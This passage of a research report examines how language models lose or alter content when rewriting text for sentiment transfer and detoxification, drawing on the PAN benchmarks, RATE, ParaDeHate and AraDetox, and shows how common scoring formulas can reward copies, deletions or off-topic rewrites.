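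Guidance reduced the edit distance of every model, so they all preserved more of the original wording. It also raised the share of flipped labels for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, but lowered it for the other five models.

GPT-4o's edit distance of 0.56 could mean that it reworded every sentence and kept all the facts, or that it deleted the last 56% of each review. Harmless rewording is less likely because embedding similarity to the source was lower for GPT-4o (0.72) than for GPT-4 (0.87). The prompt may have confused GPT-4o by asking for a "counterfactual explanation", which a model could take as a request to explain what should have been different.

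A flipped label also does not guarantee that the sentiment changed. BAE, an older program that replaces words to mislead classifiers, flipped 79.6% of the labels with an edit distance of only 0.044. Edits this small may mislead the classifier without changing a human reader's impression of the text. A model could likewise flip the label of a long review by reversing only the most emphatic opinions, which would score well but make the review incoherent.

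More recently, *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) had a model edit a review and checked the result with the classifier. If the label had not changed, the model got its attempt back with feedback and tried again. The process stopped as soon as the label flipped. The table compares one attempt using Bhattacharjee and colleagues' plain method with repeated attempts in which the model wrote criticisms of its own edits. Wang and colleagues measured embedding similarity instead of edit distance, using a different encoder from Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

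| Model | One attempt: labels flipped | One attempt: similarity | Repeated: labels flipped | Repeated: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5% | 0.584 | 98.4% | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 0.900 | 98.0% | 0.878 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 0.868 | 99.6% | 0.895 |

OLMo2 and Llama improved on both flipped labels and similarity, so at least part of the content loss in their single attempts was avoidable. Qwen's rate of flipped labels rose by 30 points, while its similarity fell slightly. The flip rates are high partly because the same classifier determined when to stop and produced the final score.

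### Why unrequested changes spoil causal tests

Some researchers rewrite reviews to measure cause and effect. If a reward model gives positive reviews higher scores, the cause may be the sentiment or something that tends to accompany it, such as careful spelling. To find out which, researchers can have a model change the sentiment of each review and then compare the scores. This test works only if the rewriting model changes nothing else.

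In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o doesn't meet this condition. Told to change only the chosen attribute in IMDb reviews, it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Some of its rewrites also changed the content. One reviewer had expected the cast's acting instructors to break in and apologise for the poor acting. In the positive version, the reviewer is amazed at the performances the instructors have crafted, and the joke about an apology is gone.

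GPT-4o could also change too little. Another reviewer called a film the worst and claimed to have been kind in giving it a 2 instead of a 1. The positive version calls the film the best but keeps the score of 2.

Reber and colleagues tested how much unrequested corrections can distort a test by using an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review, full of misspelled names, received a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Someone comparing only the two rewards would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, although the spelling made the difference.

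Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite starts with a vowel again but has no typing errors. Both rewrites have a reward of −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero.

The same method applies to sentiment. Let y be a negative review, y⁺ its positive rewrite and y⁺⁻ the version rewritten back to negative. RATE replaces the difference R(y⁺) − R(y) with

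$$R(y^{+}) - R(y^{+-})$$

where R is the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part a, which depends on the sentiment and on features that rewriting never alters, and a part b, which depends on the features ξ that rewriting may alter by accident. Then

$$R(y^{+}) - R(y) = (a_{+} - a_{-}) + (b(\xi_1) - b(\xi_0))$$

$$R(y^{+}) - R(y^{+-}) = (a_{+} - a_{-}) + (b(\xi_1) - b(\xi_2))$$

Here ξ₀ describes the original, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ describe the first and second rewrites. If GPT-4o makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, b(ξ₁) and b(ξ₂) are equal on average, and only the effect of sentiment remains. A waiter's name dropped in the first rewrite will usually be missing from the second too, so its absence cancels out.

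The calculation assumes that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of sentiment without interacting with it. The first assumption could easily fail for reviews. If a model adds enthusiastic details when it makes a review positive but removes them when it makes one negative, the two rewrites will differ in those details as well as in sentiment, and RATE would attribute the effect of both to sentiment.

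In the vowel experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typing errors the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly biased. RATE also performed well when the researchers measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. Both tests used attributes whose true effect should be about zero, and neither rewrote text to change its sentiment, so they don't establish that accidental changes cancel in sentiment transfer.

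The method also corrects only the average, so a review that loses a joke in the first rewrite doesn't get it back in the second. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, try to prevent such losses by having the user specify which content must stay fixed. Their method then looks for changes only in the rest. For a course description, that means keeping the subject and prerequisites and changing how the text presents them. Sentiment is harder to handle this way, as the cold soup example showed.

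## Lost and altered content in toxicity benchmarks

Unlike most sentiment datasets, the main detoxification benchmarks include a human rewrite of every test sentence, so researchers can compare a model's content losses with a person's. In English, the stronger prompted models keep the meaning about as often as human writers do. In some other languages, they lose it in a third or more of their rewrites. A rewrite can also pass a meaning check and still soften a criticism or add a claim.

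### How people write and check the references

Crowd workers write the ParaDetox references, and others check each one for meaning and toxicity. The English comments come from a public collection released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The training set has 11,939 pairs.

Dementieva and colleagues adapted this procedure to the nine languages of the 2024 PAN competition: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. In each language they released 400 pairs and kept 600 toxic sentences for testing. For 2025, they added 600 test sentences each in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 15 languages and 9,000 test sentences. Checking varied by language. Three Italian speakers had to agree on every Italian rewrite, while a single graduate student wrote the Japanese ones.

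Like the Yelp sentences, most of the 2024 sentences are short, at 5 to 20 tokens, and contain few details to lose. For Chinese, the organisers also required that toxic words make up less than half of a comment, so annotators had some non-toxic content to preserve.

### What the references keep

The organisers' published examples, translated here, show that the writers did not all treat insults in the same way.

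| Language | Toxic source | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| German | What a crappy year | What a bad year. |
| Spanish | This country is going to hell | Things are going very badly in this country |
| Hindi | These bastards look scared? | These people look scared? |
| Ukrainian | What the hell do I need you for, you brute | What do I need you for |
| Amharic | You filth, I don't want to see you now | You are not a good person, I don't want to see you now |

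All five references keep the topic and the main claim. The Amharic writer also treated the low opinion of the other person as content and restated it mildly, while the Ukrainian and Hindi writers dropped it. A model that used the Amharic approach in Ukrainian would preserve more of the source but match the Ukrainian reference less closely.

The organisers' instructions for model judges also include an example in which a writer calls a political party a gang of idiots and the rewrite is "They just dont know their stuff". The correct answer is that the meaning has changed, presumably because the rewrite no longer mentions the party.

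The model judge that compared the French reference rewrites with their sources gave 10.8% of them its top rating, "same content", and rated another 61.6% as slightly changed in tone. The scale combines tone and content, so a rewrite that kept every fact but sounded more polite could not get the top rating. If changes in tone and intensity don't count as losses, 96.7% of the rewrites kept their content.

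Human raters, who were a little stricter, judged in 2024 that the reference had the same meaning as its source for 96% of the English sentences they saw, 89% of the Spanish and 83% of the Russian. These references had already been through quality checks, so careful people can evidently disagree about whether a detoxified sentence keeps its meaning.

The Hebrew references differ most from their sources. Under the 2025 content score, which gives the source a weight of 0.4 and the reference 0.6, a reference whose similarity to its source is c scores

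$$0.4\,c + 0.6$$

The English references scored 0.928, which gives a c of 0.82 and agrees with the figure the organisers published a year earlier. The Hebrew references scored 0.848, which gives a c of 0.62. A model judge also accepted 58% of the Hebrew references as having the same meaning, compared with at least 84% in every other language. The Hebrew team hand-corrected drafts from a language model, and some of the drafts' changes may remain. But the judge had no Hebrew training data, so its low figure is weak evidence by itself.

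The formula may also affect the earlier comparison between human rewrites and GPT-5 Chat. In the Tatar test by Alimova and colleagues, the human rewrites had a similarity of 0.936, exactly their score under the 2025 formula. If the test used that formula, the human rewrites' actual similarity to their sources was about 0.84, and the 20-point gap overstates how much more GPT-5 Chat changed than the humans did.

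### Results in 2024

In the human ratings from 2024, a rewrite scored 1 for toxicity if it was less offensive than the source, 0.5 if the two were equally offensive, and 0 if it was more offensive, so an unchanged copy would score about 0.5. The meaning score is the share of rewrites that raters judged to have the same meaning as the source. This table shows the English results, and its last column gives the embedding similarity between rewrite and source.

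| System | Less toxic (raters) | Same meaning (raters) | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a toxicity reward | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.859 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Kimi, with examples | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.790 |
| Llama-3-70B, with examples, refusals disabled | 0.968 | 0.910 | 0.860 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.886 |
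| Llama-3-70B, with examples (team NLPunks) | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3-70B, with examples (team Iron Autobots) | 0.938 | 0.790 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 0.966 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Cotype-7B, no examples | 0.956 | 0.710 | 0.567 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.848 | 0.630 | 0.956 |

Deleting toxic words damaged the meaning most, although the embeddings barely reflected it. It turns "The bus service is crap" into "The bus service is", which is no longer a complaint. This may be why the 2025 organisers asked human writers to delete only as a last resort.

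Most of the prompted models removed toxicity about equally well but differed widely in how much meaning they kept. The four Llama-3-70B entries scored from 77% to 91% on keeping meaning. With 100 sentences rated per language, each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best and worst. Since all four used the same underlying model, at least some of the weaker entries' content loss was avoidable. The best entry had ten examples in its prompt, and its team also altered the model's weights to stop it refusing. That alteration may not have mattered much, since NLPunks reached 90% by prompting with examples. However, NLPunks also checked its English outputs by hand. Iron Autobots used examples too but reached only 79%, so examples don't guarantee a faithful rewrite.

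Mistral had the highest rating for meaning of all the systems, including the human references, although its lead over them is well within the margin of error. This is surprising because its developers trained it with a reward from a toxicity classifier, and Ziegenbein and colleagues had found that rewarding only the attribute destroyed most of the content. Mistral's rewrites had a lower non-toxicity score from the automatic classifier (0.788) than those of most other prompted or tuned models, so the training may have had only a limited effect.

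English was one of the easier languages. For six of the nine languages, the next table shows the percentage of rewrites that raters judged to have the same meaning as the original.

| System | English | Spanish | Ukrainian | Arabic | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 96 | 89 | 98 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 95 | 94 | 77 | 79 | 84 | 55 |
| Kimi, with examples | 94 | 87 | 58 | 48 | 36 | 91 |
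| Llama-3-70B, refusals disabled | 91 | 91 | 71 | 82 | 91 | 77 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 90 | 85 | 90 | 91 | 71 | 92 |
| Deleting words on a list | 63 | 83 | 87 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept the meaning of 94% of the English sentences but only 36% of the Hindi ones. Its Hindi rewrites still scored well for toxicity (0.953), so that score alone would not reveal the lost meaning. The team had built its prompt from English and Russian sentences detoxified by Kimi, which might explain part of the drop. GPT-3.5 did worst in Chinese, where it kept the meaning of 55% of the sentences.

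Deletion changed less of the text outside English, which is mostly why it appears to do much better there. Its Hindi word list has 133 entries, while its English list has 3,390. In Hindi, deletion scored 0.673 on the toxicity measure, not far above the 0.5 that an unchanged copy gets.

The Llama-3-70B system with refusals disabled had the highest average joint score from human raters across all nine languages, 0.774, compared with 0.851 for the references. Its team used a fine-tuned mT0-XL instead of Llama for Amharic.

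### Results in 2025

In 2025, a model judge replaced the human raters. The organisers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on people's answers from earlier competitions, separately for toxicity and meaning. It rated 100 sentences per language on the same scales. The figures below are means of the published scores for the nine languages that had training data.

| System | English: less toxic | English: same meaning | Nine languages: less toxic | Nine languages: same meaning |
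|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied unchanged | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.943 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.890 |
| o3-mini, no examples | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1, with written reasoning | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.828 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples per language | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
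| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek, best of several rewrites | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.961 |
| Human references | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.909 |

In English, the judge accepted at least 96% of the rewrites from every model in the table, so its verdicts barely distinguish the models. Some of them have lower embedding scores than those verdicts would suggest. For example, o3-mini scores 0.768, well below the 0.882 for deletion, either because it reworded heavily or because its rewrites moved away from both the source and the reference in meaning. The judge's near-perfect score for o3-mini favours the first explanation.

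The trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving meaning appears again across the nine languages. Given the same prompt, o3-mini produced less toxic but less faithful rewrites than GPT-4. Llama 3.1's rewrites were even less toxic and less faithful. This much loss was unnecessary, since DeepSeek's toxicity score was within a point of o3-mini's, yet the share of rewrites that the judge accepted as having the same meaning was 12 points higher for DeepSeek.

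The fine-tuned mT0-XL beat GPT-4 on the automatic scores, and Dementieva and colleagues conclude from this that effective detoxification still needs fine-tuning or advanced prompting. On the judge's scores, however, GPT-4o-mini with a fixed instruction and three examples in the relevant language matched mT0-XL on meaning and was half a point better on toxicity, which suggests that the prompting needn't be very advanced.

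Several systems also scored higher than the human references on preserving meaning. A difference of a few points is weak evidence that models are now more faithful than people, because the scores come from a small model trained on raters' yes-or-no answers. Still, some references do change the meaning of their sources, and the human raters in 2024 also preferred some systems to the references in English, Spanish and German.

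Losses were largest in the six added languages. In Tatar, the judge accepted 29% of o3-mini's rewrites and 67% of GPT-4's, compared with 85% of the human references. The fine-tuned mT0-XL reached 95% without Tatar training data, though it removed less of the toxicity than either o3-mini or GPT-4. The judge had no Tatar training data either, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between o3-mini and the human writers.

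### What the errors look like

None of these scores shows what went wrong in a rewrite. The Hebrew team was more specific, instructing its annotators to correct five faults in the model's drafts: softening too much, omitting important content, introducing new information, choosing imprecise synonyms and leaving toxic language in. The first four affect content and largely match the deletions, insertions and substitutions described at the start. The team had also put negative examples in the model's prompt to discourage unsolicited advice.

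Two datasets of model-written rewrites provide examples. *LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini to build ParaDeHate from English hate speech. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each of 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects. The Arabic examples here are translations.

| Fault | Source | Model's rewrite |
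|---|---|---|
| Softened feeling | I hate people who agree with everything I say | I find it frustrating when people always agree with me |
| Softened accusation | Probably lying anyways | It's likely not true anyway |
| Narrower claim | Atheists are cattle, brother | I think some atheists lack logic in how they present these issues |
| Added judgement | You are a shallow person | Your behaviour is superficial and disappointing |
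| Missing target | Donkeys | There is no logic in what is happening |

The second rewrite drops the accusation of lying, since a person can spread something untrue by mistake. The third changes an insult to all atheists into a criticism of some of them. A request to remove discriminatory language may require this change, but the writer had not mentioned any "issues". The fourth moves the criticism from the person to their behaviour and adds disappointment.

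The last example has little content to preserve. "Donkeys" is an insult, and any inoffensive version relies on a guess about the complaint behind it. GPT-5's standard Arabic version describes people who lack minimal awareness and understanding, which at least keeps the target. The guesses diverge widely for another message, a crude brush-off signed "with love". In GPT-5's standard Arabic version, the writer respectfully disagrees, while in its Gulf version the writer calls the other person's behaviour provocative. In Gemini's standard Arabic version, the writer advises the reader not to waste time on this nonsense.

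Loss of stance is harder to excuse. One post in ParaDeHate repeats Donald Trump's remark about the intelligence of Maxine Waters, an American politician, and complains that Trump forgot to add several cruder insults. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the complaint as a neutral statement that Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors". This keeps the facts but drops the writer's opinion. A milder version could still have said that Trump's criticism did not go far enough.

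El-Haj found that the models occasionally described a post instead of rewriting it, for example by reporting that the speaker seemed unhappy with the government's stance. Other outputs were refusals. El-Haj's team treated both kinds as invalid and generated them again, so the final dataset's error rates don't include them.

El-Haj also measured softening with three sentiment classifiers. They labelled 72% to 75% of the original posts negative, but only 49% to 54% of GPT-5's rewrites in standard Arabic and 53% to 60% of Gemini's. The prompt told both models to preserve the criticism and the sentiment. Removing insults was likely to lower the share somewhat, since insults make a negative label more likely. Yet the share fell by only 2 to 7 points in the dialect versions, which human raters found removed the offence about as often. Either the models soften more when they write standard Arabic,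 or the classifiers mislabel its formal style as neutral.

### Training data written by models

These faults can spread because researchers train other models on model-written rewrites. *LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the same collection of toxic comments that crowd workers had rewritten for ParaDetox. It then trained two copies of BART, an older text-to-text model, one on the human rewrites and one on GPT-4o-mini's.

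| Training rewrites | Attribute accuracy | Similarity to source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The paper calls the two datasets comparable in quality, but learning from GPT-4o-mini lowered the similarity of BART's rewrites to the source by 15 points, while accuracy rose only slightly. The rewrites also became more fluent. Part of the drop in similarity is harmless rewording, since human writers often change only a word or two, but the paper reports no human ratings that could separate rewording from lost content.

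ParaDeHate applied the same method to 11,905 hateful posts from four existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post, and the same model then answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the rewrite preserved the meaning and whether it was still toxic. To test the model's answers about meaning on the ParaDetox comments, the researchers computed an embedding similarity for each pair and counted anything above 0.70 as the same meaning. The two methods agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the threshold only for this comparison, not to decide which pairs stayed in the dataset.

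GPT-4o-mini's own check may not have removed anything from ParaDeHate either. The model at first failed to rewrite 4,103 posts, and a second prompt recovered 474 of them:

$$11{,}905 - 4{,}103 + 474 = 8{,}276$$

This equals the number of pairs in the finished dataset, so GPT-4o-mini approved every rewrite it produced, including the one about Maxine Waters, unless the count of failures includes pairs that failed a check. The dataset also lacks the 3,629 posts (30%) that GPT-4o-mini never rewrote.

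The rewrites' attribute accuracy of 0.98, reported earlier, is weaker evidence of detoxification than it seems, because the same classifier labeled 31% of the original hate speech non-toxic. BART trained on ParaDeHate reached an accuracy of 0.95 and a similarity to the source of 0.78. A method that steers Llama-3 by altering individual neurons did much worse, with an accuracy of 0.62 and a similarity of 0.42.

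AraDetox had more human checking. A native speaker reviewed the rewrites during construction, and three others then rated all eight versions of 300 posts. The raters did not know that models had written the versions.

| Versions | Offence removed | Meaning preserved | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard Arabic | 87% | 86% | 13% |
| GPT-5, dialects | 87–88% | 92% | 24–25% |
| Gemini, standard Arabic | 93% | 93% | 12% |
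| Gemini, dialects | 92% | 89–92% | 14–18% |

GPT-5 elaborated more than Gemini, but only in the dialects. In standard Arabic, the two added new content about equally often, and GPT-5 shortened the posts from an average of 13.2 words to 11.3. Those shorter versions had the lowest rating for meaning. For the dialect versions, the models had to detoxify a post and also put it into a particular dialect, so some of the additions may come from the dialect conversion.

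The raters did not treat every addition as a change of meaning. They judged that GPT-5's Gulf versions preserved the meaning in 91.6% of cases and added new content in 24.8%, so at least 16% of the answers must have recorded both. The PAN raters answered only the question about meaning, so they may have accepted similar additions without this showing in any score.

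## How scoring formulas reward or hide content loss

Automatic scores can miss content errors, as can yes-or-no questions about meaning. Each score measures one part of the task and will be high for some bad rewrites and low for some good ones.

| Measure | Can score too high | Can score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier | An unrelated sentence with the target attribute | A faithful rewrite that keeps a word typical of the old attribute |
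| BLEU against the source | An unchanged copy | A faithful rewrite in new words |
| Embedding similarity to the source | A near-copy with a wrong name or a missing "not" | A faithful rewrite in new words |
| Similarity to a reference | An unchanged copy, if the reference changes little | A faithful rewrite that differs from the reference |
| Fluency | Any well-formed sentence | A faithful rewrite of an ungrammatical post |

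### What classifiers leave out

A sentiment or toxicity classifier receives only the rewrite, so its score can't show whether the rewrite keeps any of the source's content. Fu and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a system could easily reach 100% attribute accuracy by generating only words typical of the target style.

Word lists are even easier to satisfy. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026), a study of detoxification on ParaDetox, counts a rewrite as non-toxic if it contains no word from a list of toxic terms. A program that just masks toxic keywords scored 100%. It also had slightly higher word overlap with the human references than Wang's first system (0.751 against 0.738). Only its fluency score reflected the damage (0.377 against 0.981).

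When a scoring formula uses the classifier's probability instead of its yes-or-no decision, a system can raise that probability by making an already inoffensive rewrite blander, which may remove content. The toxicity score that Protasov and colleagues proposed, and that PAN adopted in 2025, reduces this incentive because further softening gains nothing once a rewrite is as inoffensive as the human reference.

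Mir and colleagues scored rewrites by how far their sentiment moved from the source, with negative scores for movement in the wrong direction. This gives partial credit for partial changes, but it also rewards exaggeration. Turning "Matt wasn't that cool" into "Matt was super cool" would probably score higher than the more faithful "Matt was cool".

### Copies, rewordings and references

Every word a faithful rewrite changes lowers its similarity score, even when the request requires the change. Copying the source or deleting words from it avoids most of this penalty, which is why the word-list program at PAN 2024 scored so high on similarity even though it damaged the meaning.

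Comparing the output with a human reference doesn't remove the advantage of copying. Recall the complaint about "joes", whose reference changes only the two uses of "worse" to "better". If a system copies the complaint unchanged, 10 of its 12 words match the reference, as do 8 of 11 two-word sequences, 7 of 10 three-word sequences and 6 of 9 four-word sequences. Its BLEU is

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{12} \cdot \tfrac{8}{11} \cdot \tfrac{7}{10} \cdot \tfrac{6}{9}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.73$$

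The positive version from Reif and colleagues' model shares only the words "has" and "since" with the reference, and they share no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0. A paraphrase that kept all the content would also score 0 if its wording differed as much from the reference.

The same thing happens over whole test sets. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) compared published systems on the 1,000 Yelp sentences with human references. Unchanged copies of the input had a BLEU of 31.4, well above the best system's 22.5, but an attribute accuracy of only 2.4%.

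Protasov and colleagues suggested comparing each rewrite with both the source and the reference, as PAN did in 2025. Under the weights that *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* lists, and with the English similarity of about 0.82 between source and reference, an unchanged copy scores

$$0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.82 \approx 0.89$$

The copy's score is only slightly below the 0.93 that the English references get. A faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.80 to both the source and the reference would get only 0.80, less than the copy. PAN's fluency measure also uses the reference, so such a rewrite could lose points on both similarity and fluency.

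### Names, numbers and negations

Embedding similarity is meant to be high for a paraphrase in new words, but it can also be high for a sentence with the opposite meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and with a negated version. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. One encoder gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

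On a larger dataset, when people had rated the similarity of a sentence and its paraphrase between 0.8 and 1, the encoders scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase in about 23% of cases. This rose to about 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

An added or missing "not" is nearly always an error in detoxification, but in sentiment transfer it may be what the user requested, as when "I will be back" becomes "I will not be back". An encoder that is largely insensitive to negation therefore gives this correct rewrite a suitably high content score, but it also gives a high score to a rewrite with a negation in the wrong place.

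*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on a wider range of errors. The researchers' program converted a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changed one element and generated a new sentence from the graph. In one example, it changed a sentence about bureaucrats who earned more than David Cameron, then the British prime minister, to say that they earned less. The researchers then checked whether each encoder scored a true paraphrase as more similar to the original than the altered sentence was.

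LaBSE, the encoder in the PAN content scores, succeeded 97% of the time when the paraphrases shared about 90% of their words with the originals. Its success rate fell to 55%, barely better than guessing, when the overlap was about 40%. Detoxification can need either kind of paraphrase, since replacing one swear word changes little of a comment, while restating an angry comment may change most of it.

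Role swaps, such as turning "the snake bites the tiger" into "the tiger bites the snake", were particularly hard to detect. They made up about 16% of the altered sentences and 21% of the encoders' errors, while negations made up 37% of the sentences and 29% of the errors. (The study labels these error figures as rates for each kind of change, but they add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.)

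The 55% figure means that a high similarity score is weak evidence that every fact survived. It isn't an estimate of LaBSE's accuracy on a detoxification benchmark, because Li and colleagues kept only sentences that another model confidently judged to contradict the original. Ordinary rewriting errors aren't selected to cause encoder errors.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

The formula that combines the measures determines how much content a system can lose without losing its place in a ranking. Take three possible rewrites of a toxic comment, with invented scores:

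| Rewrite | Attribute | Similarity | Fluency | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Off-topic neutral sentence | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Both formulas rank the faithful rewrite first, but the two failures have means close to its own. A rougher faithful rewrite that scored 0.70 on every measure would have a mean of 0.70, which is lower than the off-topic sentence's mean. Its product would be 0.34, which is higher than the off-topic sentence's 0.20.

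Multiplication works well here because the off-topic sentence has a low similarity score. But some encoders give high scores even to unrelated texts, as happened with the randomly paired reviews in Fu and colleagues' experiment. If the off-topic sentence had a similarity of 0.86 and the faithful rewrite 0.95, the off-topic sentence would score higher, with a product of 0.86 against 0.77.

A possible solution is to subtract the score that unrelated texts typically get. Pang proposed a formula of this kind, in which A is the attribute score, B is content similarity and C is perplexity:

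$$G = \Big([A - t_1]_+ \cdot [B - t_2]_+ \cdot \min\{[t_3 - C]_+,\ [C - t_4]_+\}\Big)^{1/3}$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a rewrite scores 0 if its attribute score or similarity does not exceed its threshold. Perplexity has a lower limit as well as an upper one because an unnatural string of common words can have a very low perplexity. With a similarity threshold of 0.86, the off-topic sentence in the last example would score 0.

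Pang proposes asking people to choose the better rewrite in many pairs, then adjusting the thresholds to reproduce their choices. Pang recommends doing this separately for each dataset, since an attribute score might range from 0.4 to 0.6 across models on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. The paper doesn't test the formula.

### Why the order of averaging matters

Even with well-scaled measures, a product can mislead if researchers average each measure over the test set before multiplying. The system described earlier, which copied one sentence and answered the other off topic, averaged 0.5 on each measure. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but multiplying the measures for each sentence first gives a score of 0.

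For attribute scores $a_i$ and similarities $s_i$, the two results are related by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i s_i = \bar{a}\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{cov}(a, s)$$

where the bars denote averages and cov is the covariance, which is negative when outputs with high attribute scores tend to have low similarity. In this example it is −0.25, which cancels the product of the averages exactly. Multiplying averages leaves out the covariance and so hides a system that changes the attribute only in the outputs that lose the content.

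Real scores show the same effect. On Krishna and colleagues' formality benchmark, the system that mixed copies with random sentences in the target style had a product of averages of 0.204, and one of the published systems had 0.202, although their J scores were far apart.

Krishna and colleagues proposed this sentence-level score in 2020. Of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed, only five combined their measures, and three of those did so sentence by sentence. The practice has since spread to detoxification, where Alimova and colleagues still used a sentence-level product in 2026.

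Krishna and colleagues designed the score for style changes that preserve meaning, and they deliberately excluded sentiment from their tests. In sentiment transfer, the similarity factor also penalises the requested reversal of sentiment, so even a perfect rewrite may score well below 1.

A sentence-level product of scores can also reward a deliberate trick. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) replaced each Yelp rewrite that had the wrong sentiment with a successful rewrite of a different review, choosing the one in the same batch that shared the most wording with the failed rewrite's source. This raised sentiment accuracy to 100%. BLEU against the sources changed no more than it did when they retrained the same system, and BLEU against the human references increased.

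Replacing failed rewrites with text about other customers' experiences made the content worse. It would still raise the sentence-level product if the attribute score were yes-or-no, because a failed rewrite scores 0 and its replacement scores above 0 as long as its similarity and fluency are above 0. Systems that retrieve or imitate common reviews could gain in the same way without anyone intending to cheat.

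### Weights and minimum scores

Some formulas give the measures different weights. Wang's detoxification system, for example, ranks candidate rewrites by

$$U = 0.55\,(1 - T) + 0.30\,S + 0.15\,F$$

where T is toxicity, S is content similarity and F is fluency. In the following invented example, the last column gives each candidate's result with equal weights.

| Candidate | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | U | Equal weights |
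|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.733 |
| Faithful but partly toxic | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.758 | 0.833 |

The heavy weight on non-toxicity is just enough to rank the off-topic sentence first. Fu and colleagues argued that the weights should depend on whether the change of style or the content matters more for a given use. A platform might reasonably care more about removing abuse than a person toning down an email would, but neither would want an unrelated sentence.

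To prevent this, Wang's system considers U only for candidates that score at least 0.72 for similarity and 0.70 for fluency. The off-topic sentence falls below the similarity minimum, so the faithful candidate wins. If no candidate meets both minimums, the system rejects them all. This approach is closer to the thresholds in the task's formal definition than a plain weighted sum is.

A minimum similarity score doesn't prevent smaller content losses, because U still lets a system offset them with lower toxicity. A drop in similarity from 0.95 to 0.73 lowers U by 0.066, which a gain of 0.12 in non-toxicity makes up for. A minimum also can't exclude a fluent near-copy with the wrong name if the similarity measure doesn't detect the error.

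### Masking the attribute words

A better content score has to ignore the changes the user requested and detect any others. Mir and colleagues tried to do this for sentiment by replacing opinion words, such as "horrible" and "marvelous", with a placeholder in both the source and the rewrite before comparing them. To find these words, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish positive from negative reviews and took the words that most influenced its decisions.

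The restaurant review from the start of this report shows the benefit. Suppose the list contains "cold", "hot", "forgot" and "remembered":

| Rewrite | BLEU against source | BLEU with masking |
|---|---|---|
| The pasta was hot and our waiter, Luca, remembered the wine. | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| The pizza was hot and our waiter, Luca, remembered the wine. | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Without masking, the required changes account for most of the lost points. With masking, the only deduction is for changing the dish.

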